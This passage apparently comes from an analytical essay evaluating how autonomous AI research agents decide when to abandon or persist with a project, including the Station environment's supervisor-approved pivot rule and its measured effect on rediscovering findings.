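All three decisions look sensible. On house prices, the system had covered 94% of the distance to its target, while on the tweets it had covered 58% and its last changes had barely helped. But the developers report only what happened before each decision. They didn't continue the tweet project to see whether a different approach would have reached 0.835, so nobody checked the decision to stop. It would have been easy to check, because the competition is public and many people have published their solutions.

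Station, the environment whose agents write their own pivot policies, also limits when they can pivot. According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, each agent must submit a proposal to a supervising agent and promise to pursue it for a fixed period. The supervisor allows an early pivot only in exceptional cases, such as when essential software is unavailable. Every 50 time steps, the agents must also pause and consider whether their direction is still worth pursuing. GPT-5.5 writes all of these reflections, whichever model runs the agent.

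The developers tested both mechanisms together on one task, in which agents had to rediscover 11 findings about how a game-playing network plans its moves. With the mechanisms, the agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. Without them, they recovered 57.9%, or about two findings fewer. The average project also got shorter, from 67.0 time steps to 55.5. This comparison of two policies on the same problem is better evidence than a few sensible-looking decisions. But there were only three runs of each version, and removing both mechanisms at once can't show which of them helped.

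The choice of task also favoured persistence. The question came from a paper that a leading conference had selected for a talk, so the agents were working on something certain to yield findings. On a question with nothing to find, a rule against pivoting would mostly waste time. Even on this task, one of the original paper's authors scored 75% of the agents' 24 other proposals 1 or 2 out of 5, so the supervisor may have held some agents to directions they should have dropped.

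The developers don't report testing the pivots that the supervisor refused. They could do so by forking the run at a random sample of refusals, letting one copy of the agent pivot and holding the other to its commitment. If the research questions included some dead ends, comparing the results would show whether the supervisor is preventing premature abandonment or enforcing bad commitments.
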